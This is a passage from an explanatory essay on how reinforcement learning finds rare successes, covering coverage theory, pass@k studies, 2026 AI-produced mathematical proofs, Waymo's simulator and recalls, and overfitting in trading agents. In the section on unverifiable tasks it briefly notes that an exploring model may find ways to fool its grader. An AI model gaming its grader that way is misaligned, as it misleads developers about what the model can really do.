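If one answer in a group of 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If eight are right, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. A rare success has a strong effect. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model can then change only through a penalty, used in some versions, for drifting from its starting point.

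If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a solution with a 1% chance per attempt, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success. For a solution with a one-in-a-million chance, 4,000 such groups on a single problem, or 64,000 attempts, have only about a 6% chance of containing at least one success. Reaching a 50% chance would take about 693,000 attempts.

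This calculation assumes that p stays the same. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easier problems can raise p on a hard one. Much of the disagreement is about how much it can raise p.

### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure the gaps in a base model with a ratio much like the one in concentrability. Let π be a policy that answers well and π̂ the base model. The coverage profile is

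Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random problem and y an answer drawn from π. It is the share of π's answers that the base model produces at most 1/N times as often as π does, so a low value is good. They prove that if someone draws about N answers from the base model and keeps the best, the result falls short of π by an amount of the same order as Cov_N.

Developers usually judge pretraining by prediction loss, which is, apart from a constant, the average logarithm of the same ratio, with π standing for the source of the training text. Two models can have the same average but differ in how often the ratio is large. Suppose model A gives every good answer a thousandth of the probability it should have, while model B is perfect on 90% of problems but gives good answers to the rest only 10⁻³⁰ of the right probability. Both have the same loss. With N = 100, A's coverage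 profile is 100% and B's is 10%. With N = 10,000, A's falls to zero while B's is still 10%. Loss therefore can't show which model is the better starting point, because that depends on how many attempts the developer can make.

Loss also accumulates over the length of an answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the part of the loss that training can reduce was proportional to answer length, while coverage did not depend on length. During training, the loss kept falling even when coverage got worse. Coverage predicted success within N attempts better than loss did when N was large.

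The proof is about picking the best of several answers, and Chen and colleagues say that the role of coverage in methods such as GRPO is less well understood. Developers also cannot calculate the coverage profile exactly, because they do not know π. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found a practical substitute in the number of test problems a base model could solve within a given number of attempts. The higher this number was, the more problems the model solved after reinforcement learning. They also found that adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gains from reinforcement learning on hard problems far more than quadrupling the model's size did.

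### Changing the starting probability

In August 2026, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested the principle in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by changing how likely models were to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They trained one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unmodified. They then gave all three copies the same sparse reward, earned only for the exact quotation. The table shows how often each copy produced it before and after reinforcement learning, as a percentage of 10,000 samples.

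| Model | Raised probability | Unmodified | Lowered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Every copy that started at zero stayed there, including the unmodified version of the largest model. A copy that started at 3.5% reached almost complete success, but only after 40 training steps with little progress.

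Clay and colleagues repeated the test on one problem from a mathematics competition. The unmodified model solved it in 3.9% of attempts, and training with the sparse reward raised the success rate to 10.2%. When a second language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five key steps, the rate rose to 92.2%. They conclude that a good enough reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

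Their results don't fully support that conclusion. A model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 64, so it could already find the solution. The copy trained to avoid the right answer never produced it with either reward. Partial credit did teach that copy some of the steps, since its average reward rose to about 0.6. But the researchers could award partial credit only because they already knew the steps of the solution, and nobody knows those for an unsolved problem.

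### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably, an effect they call sharpening. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to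 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@64. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The model found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

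They found that copying the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. This fits the view that the limit comes from the data, since the copied reasoning is new data. But DeepSeek-R1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show where its skill came from.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts each, while its trained version solved 19. The developers then cancelled a longer training run. They acknowledge that they did not test ProRL, a method that its own developers claim does expand what a model can do.

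ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains a model for thousands of steps on a wide variety of tasks and periodically resets the reference model that the trained model must stay close to. If skill on easier problems gradually makes harder ones solvable, short training runs would be too brief to show the effect. However, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance under ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps.

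Bansal and colleagues offer another explanation. They pretrained a model with a billion weights and applied reinforcement learning at various stages. When they applied it directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. Pass@32 fell only when they had first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, which suggests that imitation narrows the range of answers. Imitation can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Also, 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up. So may the 16 attempts given to the base model in *KARL* (2026), where the trained agent did better with only two.

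A stronger result comes from *h1* (2025), which joined school mathematics problems into longer and longer chains. A model trained on these chains did much better than its starting version even with 128 attempts per problem, whereas a model given ordinary training on the single problems did no better than that version.

### Building new strategies from known parts

The two sides may partly be describing the same process at different scales. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems, where the model often succeeds, raises each step to 90%, it finds the whole solution 12% of the time. This is sharpening, because the model could already do every step, but before training it almost never produced the complete solution.

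Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe studied this in an artificial language of 20 symbols in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026). They pretrained a small model on single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, earning a reward only if the final symbol was right. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

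At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, even though neither level appeared in training. Sixty per cent of the training problems could be solved with single steps alone, and the rest were only one or two steps too long, so the model could earn rewards long before it could solve the hardest problems. It first got better at single steps and only later began to combine them. By about the 12,500th round of training, it was using combined steps more often than single ones.

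Comparing right answers with wrong ones was also important. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in two of four right answers and nine of twelve wrong ones. GRPO makes the shortcut less common because a larger share of the wrong answers contain it. A simpler method that only imitates right answers copies the shortcut. In the experiment, that method improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, and it produced far more invalid shortcuts.

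Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The model also applied a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required, and correctly simplified seven of nine test circuits where the shortcut was useful.

Being able to do each part of a task is not always enough to learn the whole. In *Primitives and Paths* (November 2026), Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly. Qu then tested them, before and after reinforcement learning, on sequences of two to four operations that used both. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

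| Model | Taught the two operations separately | Also shown 100 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 |

Without examples of combinations, two of the models never improved. Gemma did, although it had also failed every test problem before reinforcement. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma could solve six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for reinforcement to start improving it.

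Together, the two studies give a fairly precise answer for small, artificial tasks. A model can learn to solve problems it has never solved before if it sometimes earns a reward on related problems and what it learns there carries over. If it never earns a reward anywhere, it learns nothing. The first finding supports the view that shared structure can replace full coverage, and the second fits the view that data set the limit. Pretraining also has to supply more than isolated facts. In the July study, shortcuts emerged readily only when the pretraining text contained runs of simplifying steps, and the same number of scattered steps did not work.

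### Making unlikely attempts more common

Developers can find more of the good solutions by sampling more answers per problem. BroRL draws 512 instead of 16. Training on a small sample can reduce the probability of right answers that the sample missed, which may explain part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. A model that had stopped improving under ProRL began to improve again under BroRL. Bansal and colleagues, however, found that sampling more answers per problem made no difference to the final result in their experiments. Even with 512 answers, a solution that the model produces once in a million tries has only a 0.05% chance of appearing.

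Rewarding variety is a more direct approach. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, summarise each answer as a list of numbers h taken from the model's internal state, and add a bonus proportional to

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

where Σ is a matrix that records which directions the group's answers already cover. If 15 answers take one approach and a single answer takes an unrelated one, each of the 15 gets a bonus of about 1/15 and the odd one out gets about 1. The rewards now differ even if all 16 answers are wrong, so the advantages are no longer zero. They push the model towards something different, though not necessarily towards something right.

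On a set of competition problems, a model trained with this bonus solved as many within 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO did within 256. It also kept up with the base model when given many attempts, while the plain GRPO model fell behind. Its answers were less probable under the base model, so it was doing more than sharpening. Tuyls and colleagues also used the same measure only to pick varied answers from models that were already trained. Strong models nearly always benefited, but weak ones gained nothing or got worse, so a model needs to understand a problem fairly well before picking varied answers helps.

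*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective instead, which produced a small gain. With many attempts, the resulting model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version could solve.

### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

The experiments so far used small models, but much larger ones have since produced results that were in nobody's training data. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the model used standard tools from algebraic number theory, a field that mathematicians had considered far removed from the problem. The proof combined known parts in a new way, like the strategies in Abdulsalam and colleagues'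 experiment.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, seems to go further. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is computationally intractable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the two codes familiar from earlier work (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

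According to Quanta Magazine, AI has also found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. A system that only repeated its training text would have repeated the paper's claim that no such object could exist.

These results refute the claim that a model can only return what people have already written, which is the strongest version of the view that data set the limit. They don't settle the dispute over sharpening, because we can't tell from a proof how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and a long search during use each contributed. A sharpened model can also find something new if it makes a very large number of attempts and there is a way to recognise the right one.

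An exact checker makes an unlikely success worth waiting for, in training and in use, because failed attempts use only computing time and wrong answers do not pass. Even in mathematics, the check must be exact. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after the October release and corrected 14 others because of sign errors. Aaronson notes that only some of the results had Lean certificates.

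### Where nobody can check the answer

Rare successes are also hard to pick out if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a good solution turns up once in a million attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand. About 1,000 bad answers then pass for every good one, and training reinforces all of them. The rarer the solution, the more accurate the checker has to be. Checking only the final answer can cause this problem even in mathematics. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) points out that even a perfect answer checker rewards a lucky guess after inconclusive reasoning.

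A model's scores can improve even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained two models with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics problems. A Qwen model that was already good at mathematics improved, but OLMo 3's score on school mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32%. Random rewards tend to strengthen whatever a model already does most often, which helps only if that behavior is correct.

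Programs cannot exactly check much of what people want from an agent. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August 2026 that the company's Astra model was not creating new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Astra's successors may do both, but no program can verify that a conjecture is interesting the way Lean can verify that a proof is correct. Tuyls and colleagues list exploration without checkable rewards as an open problem, because a model encouraged to try unusual things may also find unusual ways to fool its grader.

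Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others, but developers cannot assume they will, since a small model trained in one environment lost skill in others in the experiments. Failures also do more harm in the physical world. A program can safely discard 64,000 failed proofs, but a car's developers have to use a simulator for most of its attempts to avoid a child on a dark road. The simulator then also has to check those attempts, which it does imperfectly.

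## Did simulation prepare driverless cars for rare events?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, provides the best-documented test of whether simulation and real experience together can prepare an agent for rare events in the physical world. It has nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. US law requires it to report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so many of its failures become public.

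Reinforcement learning is only part of how driverless cars learn. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. Imitation worked well in easy situations that the recordings covered, and adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%. Waymo has not published how much each method contributes to the system in its taxis. Coverage matters for both methods, because a policy that imitates human drivers has no examples of situations those drivers never met.

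### How many miles a rare event takes

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The record is strong evidence against any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

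Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. With one death, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles.

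Simulated miles accumulate much faster, and the same rule applies to them. Three billion simulated miles without a death would lower the limit to one death per billion miles, but only for traffic like that in the simulator.

### What the Waymo World Model generates

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a learned driving simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to generate video with matching readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to Waymo, most driving simulators are trained only on their own company's recordings, whereas Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos and can show situations that no Waymo car has met. Examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, and a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

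Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, by rearranging the road, traffic lights and other road users, or by sending the simulated car along a different route from the one a real car took. With the last method, they can test whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded drive fail when the new route strays too far from what the cameras recorded. The World Model fills in the missing views, but those parts of the scene are guesses.

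Waymo says in an announcement that its driving system covers billions of miles in simulation, and that practice with rare scenes ensures it can handle them "long before it encounters them in the real world". The announcement supports this with sample scenes, but it includes no measurement of how accurately the simulation predicts other drivers or how much the practice improves driving. Realistic-looking scenes are also not enough for training, because a model may draw a flood convincingly and still get wrong whether a car driving into it would float.

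### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. When the city urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

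The cars could already cross a dark junction, and the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but a large fleet had never before faced thousands of dark junctions at once. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would probably have recorded a success, so finding the fault would have required simulating the whole fleet and the staff who answer its requests.

A small shortage of operators can have a large effect. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes and ask for help at one in ten of them, and each request takes a minute to answer. The fleet then makes ten requests a minute. Twelve operators keep the queue short, but with five it grows until half the fleet is standing still. The remaining cars then make five requests a minute, the most that five operators can answer, and each waiting car blocks its junction for about 50 minutes.

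Millions of safe miles are weak evidence about the risk of a failure like this one. When an event affects a whole city at once, the cars' experiences are not independent, so the number of trials is closer to the number of blackouts than to the number of junctions crossed. Even if Waymo had handled this blackout perfectly, the upper limit on its chance of failing in the next one, at 95% confidence, would still be 95%.

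Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars. With a large fleet, the precaution became dangerous, because a line of stationary cars can block an ambulance. After the blackout, Waymo revised the procedure for its current fleet size and gave the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

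### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. Such a recall changes the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, and does not necessarily take them off the road.

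Two months earlier, Waymo had shown a simulated flood among its sample scenes, a suburban cul-de-sac under standing water with furniture floating in it. Waymo has not said whether its driving system ever practised in that scene, so the accident is not evidence that such practice fails. The difference in speed between the scene and the accident may also matter, because cars enter a cul-de-sac slowly, whereas the recall concerns roads with higher speeds.

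The car noticed the water but chose the wrong response, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not have solved this problem. Suppose that stopping for water carries a penalty of 1 each time, for the delay and the risk that the car behind runs into it. Driving through slowly carries no penalty unless the water is deep, which happens once in 1,000 times. Stopping is then the better policy only if the penalty for losing the car is more than 1,000. A car can learn this in simulation only if the simulator includes deep water often enough, makes a car in deep water behave as a real one would, and attaches a large enough penalty to the loss. Depth is especially difficult because the surface hides it. Video from the internet shows what floods look like but seldom comes with depth measurements.

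Waymo first restricted where and when the cars could drive. On the day of the accident, it changed their maps and excluded weather and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) confirms that a permanent remedy was still in development three weeks later. SFist (2026) reported that later in May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because more cars had driven into flooded areas despite the restrictions.

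### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana says that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director gives construction and police activity as examples.

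On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. The second cause resembles the failure during the blackout, because avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both familiar tasks, and the software failed when they conflicted.

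Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated all of them by 29 June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also enabled its remote staff to help more.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes this manoeuvre, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to clear the road ahead. No sign or signal marks it, and drivers who have never seen it usually work out that they should stay behind.

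California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It noted that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. Waymo stopped its freeway service across the country and, on 19 November, filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. It attributed the problem to unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 20 November, Waymo was still working on the remedy.

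Waymo filed another recall at the same time, after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction, lost sight of the officer, and was in a collision. To act correctly there, a car has to remember the instruction after it can no longer see the officer. The current camera image is therefore only part of the state, and it may look ordinary.

The repeated repairs weaken, but do not refute, the view that agents can close such gaps by continuing to learn. An update reaches every car within days, which is a real advantage over teaching each human driver separately. But the June update did not prevent November's incursions, and the same pattern occurred with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations now under federal investigation came after that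 update. In Go, defensive training likewise made KataGo good against the attacks it had practised on, but variations still beat it. Waymo has not published enough detail to show whether its November failures were variations of this sort or the original fault, incompletely repaired.

### Which events are rare

Only some of these situations fit the term companies often use for them, "edge cases", which means events so unusual that nobody prepared for them. On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked junctions after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and at least two drove over exploding fireworks. In a letter that month, quoted by Entrepreneur, a federal regulator objected that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'."

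An event that is rare for one driver can be common for a fleet. If a car meets a certain kind of emergency once in 100,000 miles, a typical American driver might go several years between encounters. A fleet that drives 270 million miles will meet it about 2,700 times. Developers then have plenty of real examples to learn from, so a failure in such a scene is hard to blame on a lack of data.

Road construction and flooding are also common. The World Model's most striking scenes, such as the elephant and the tornado, are far less common than any of the events that caused Waymo's recalls. Engineers can also use the simulator to generate ordinary hazards, such as cones and police cars. It is harder to choose which of the countless arrangements of cones, police cars and other traffic to simulate, and to decide how the car should respond in each.

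### What the crash record measures

Waymo's cars still have far fewer crashes than human drivers. Comparing the two fairly is difficult because for years Waymo had to report contacts as slight as a scraped underside, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and Waymo correct for this in opposite ways.

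In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) excluded trivial crashes from the driverless record. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that test, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver. They then compared Waymo's rate with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. Waymo instead counts every crash with a reported injury and raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

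| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 171 million |
| Roads compared | No freeways | No freeways |
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 92% lower |

Because the injury figures agree closely, neither correction is likely to explain the result. However, the IIHS figure depends on subjective judgement, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in its 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes.

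Waymo also didn't cause most of the serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always because it was too cautious, such as when it stopped in a bad place.

There is enough data to conclude that Waymo's cars are in fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be. Up to December 2025, they were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have been in about 38. Even allowing for chance, the 95% upper limit on the expected number for Waymo's cars is about eight. Figures that Waymo published in September cover 270 million miles up to June 2026 and show a 95% reduction in these crashes.

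Deaths alone are harder to assess. Waymo's total now almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's summary doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's record is compatible with a rate up to 2.7 times the human one. Ruling out a rate above the human one would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

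### What an average can hide

A driverless car's average crash rate barely changes even if the car always fails to handle a rare hazard. Up to December 2025, Waymo's cars were in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.90 for human drivers. If the cars met another hazard once every ten million miles, and it injured someone every time, Waymo's rate would rise to 0.81. That would be 79% below the human rate instead of 82%.

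Passengers on ordinary city streets can still trust the average, provided that the future resembles the period in the data, because a hazard that adds little to their total risk matters little to them. The average is a poorer guide when conditions change or when many cars can fail together. Neither comparison in the table includes freeways, so neither could be used to predict how the cars would behave in a freeway construction zone. Driving records from dry cities also give little information about floods.

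The statistics leave out some failures. Waymo reported no collision in the closed lanes, the car in the flood was empty, and the blackout caused delays, so none of these would count as an injury crash. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it omits freeways and counts only crashes in which something touches a Waymo car.

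The crash record also does not show how much simulation contributed. Waymo's cars have detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, remote staff and limits on where they drive, and nobody has published a comparison with cars that trained without a simulator. The IIHS data end more than a year before Waymo announced the World Model, so the results cannot be due to that model, although Waymo used other simulators earlier.

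Testing a hazard directly is a much more efficient way to learn about it than driving more average miles. If Waymo wanted to show that its cars fail in fewer than 1% of freeway construction zones, it would need about 300 independent successes in zones that represent the full variety of real ones. It can collect these with a trained employee behind the wheel, as it is now doing on freeways, and add simulated zones to widen the range. Before it lifts the ban, the California DMV is asking for this kind of evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Such a test is possible because earlier failures have already revealed the hazard.

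## Do markets produce conditions that no history contains?

A fund cannot arrange 300 market crashes the way Waymo can send cars through 300 construction zones with an employee behind the wheel. The fund has one record of past prices with a few crises in it, and the traders, lenders and laws behind those prices have since changed. A large fund's own trades also change the prices it gets. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for investment managers, list most of these problems among the main obstacles to using trading agents. They warn that a policy learned from history may become harmful when conditions change.

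### One history with few crises in it

Even a market whose rules never change can require more training data than history provides. Halperin and colleagues describe an agent that traded one simulated asset whose price kept drifting back to a fixed level. Anyone who knows this can make money with little risk, but the agent had to learn it. After training for ten million steps, it made steady profits over 5,000 new steps. At one step per trading day, the training would take about 40,000 years. The agent learned inefficiently because it kept a separate estimate for every combination of price and holding, and its estimates were still poor at prices it had rarely seen.

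Recording more assets helps only to a limited extent, because assets move together. If every pair of shares has a correlation of ρ, the average of N shares varies as much as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 shares are equivalent to about five independent ones. If a crisis raises the correlation to 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1.25.

Market records contain very few crises on which to test a strategy. Suppose a strategy would have survived all five crises in a long record. Even if every crisis were an independent draw from the same distribution, the 95% upper confidence limit on the strategy's chance of failing in the next one would be 45%.

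### How a worthless strategy comes to look good

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices to calculate what it would have earned. Suppose a firm backtests 1,024 worthless strategies over ten years, and each has a 50% chance of beating the market in any year. On average, one of them will beat the market in all ten years by luck.

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but chance moves the measured annual ratio up or down by about 1/√T over T years of data. The table shows the best ratio a firm should expect to find among independent, worthless strategies.

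| Strategies tried | Best ratio over 4 years | Best ratio over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 1.54 |

Each winner's expected ratio in the following year is still zero. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because training searches an enormous number of policies for one that does well on a single history.

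The usual safeguard is to test the finished agent on a later period. *Navigating Black Swan Events in Algorithmic Trading* (Villamarín Díaz and Guerrero-Mosquera, 2023) reports such a test for five learning algorithms that traded JPMorgan Chase shares. DQN, the only one with a neural network, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.75 on the period it trained on, against 0.112 for buying and holding the shares. In a later period that was not chosen for a crash, its ratio was −1.471. The other four algorithms, which stored their values in tables, did less well in training but continued to beat buy-and-hold in the later period. A table that sorts each of three market indicators into ten classes has far less capacity than a network to memorise chance patterns in one price history.

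A later period is a fair test only once. If developers look at the result, change the agent and test again, they are using that period to choose the agent. They can also design for events they already know about. Anyone designing an agent today knows that markets crashed in March 2020 and recovered within months, and can build in precautions that few people would have thought of in 2019.

### What a new regime does to the guarantees

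Overfitting would be a problem even if a market's rules never changed. When they do change, the coverage theorems no longer apply in their original form. Let z stand for the market regime, P_z(s′ | s, a) for the transition probabilities in that regime, and μ(z | s, a) for the share of recorded cases of state s and action a that came from it. An agent that does not distinguish regimes learns from the mixture

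P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(z | s, a) · P_z(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the regimes in the record.

Suppose that buying after a sharp fall earns 1% on average in a calm regime and loses 3% on average when borrowers have to sell. If 90% of the recorded falls happened in calm regimes, buying earned an average of 0.6%, so the agent learns to buy. Once forced selling begins, it loses an average of 3% per purchase. Concentrability cannot detect this danger, because sharp falls may be as common in use as in the data, which gives a ratio of 1.

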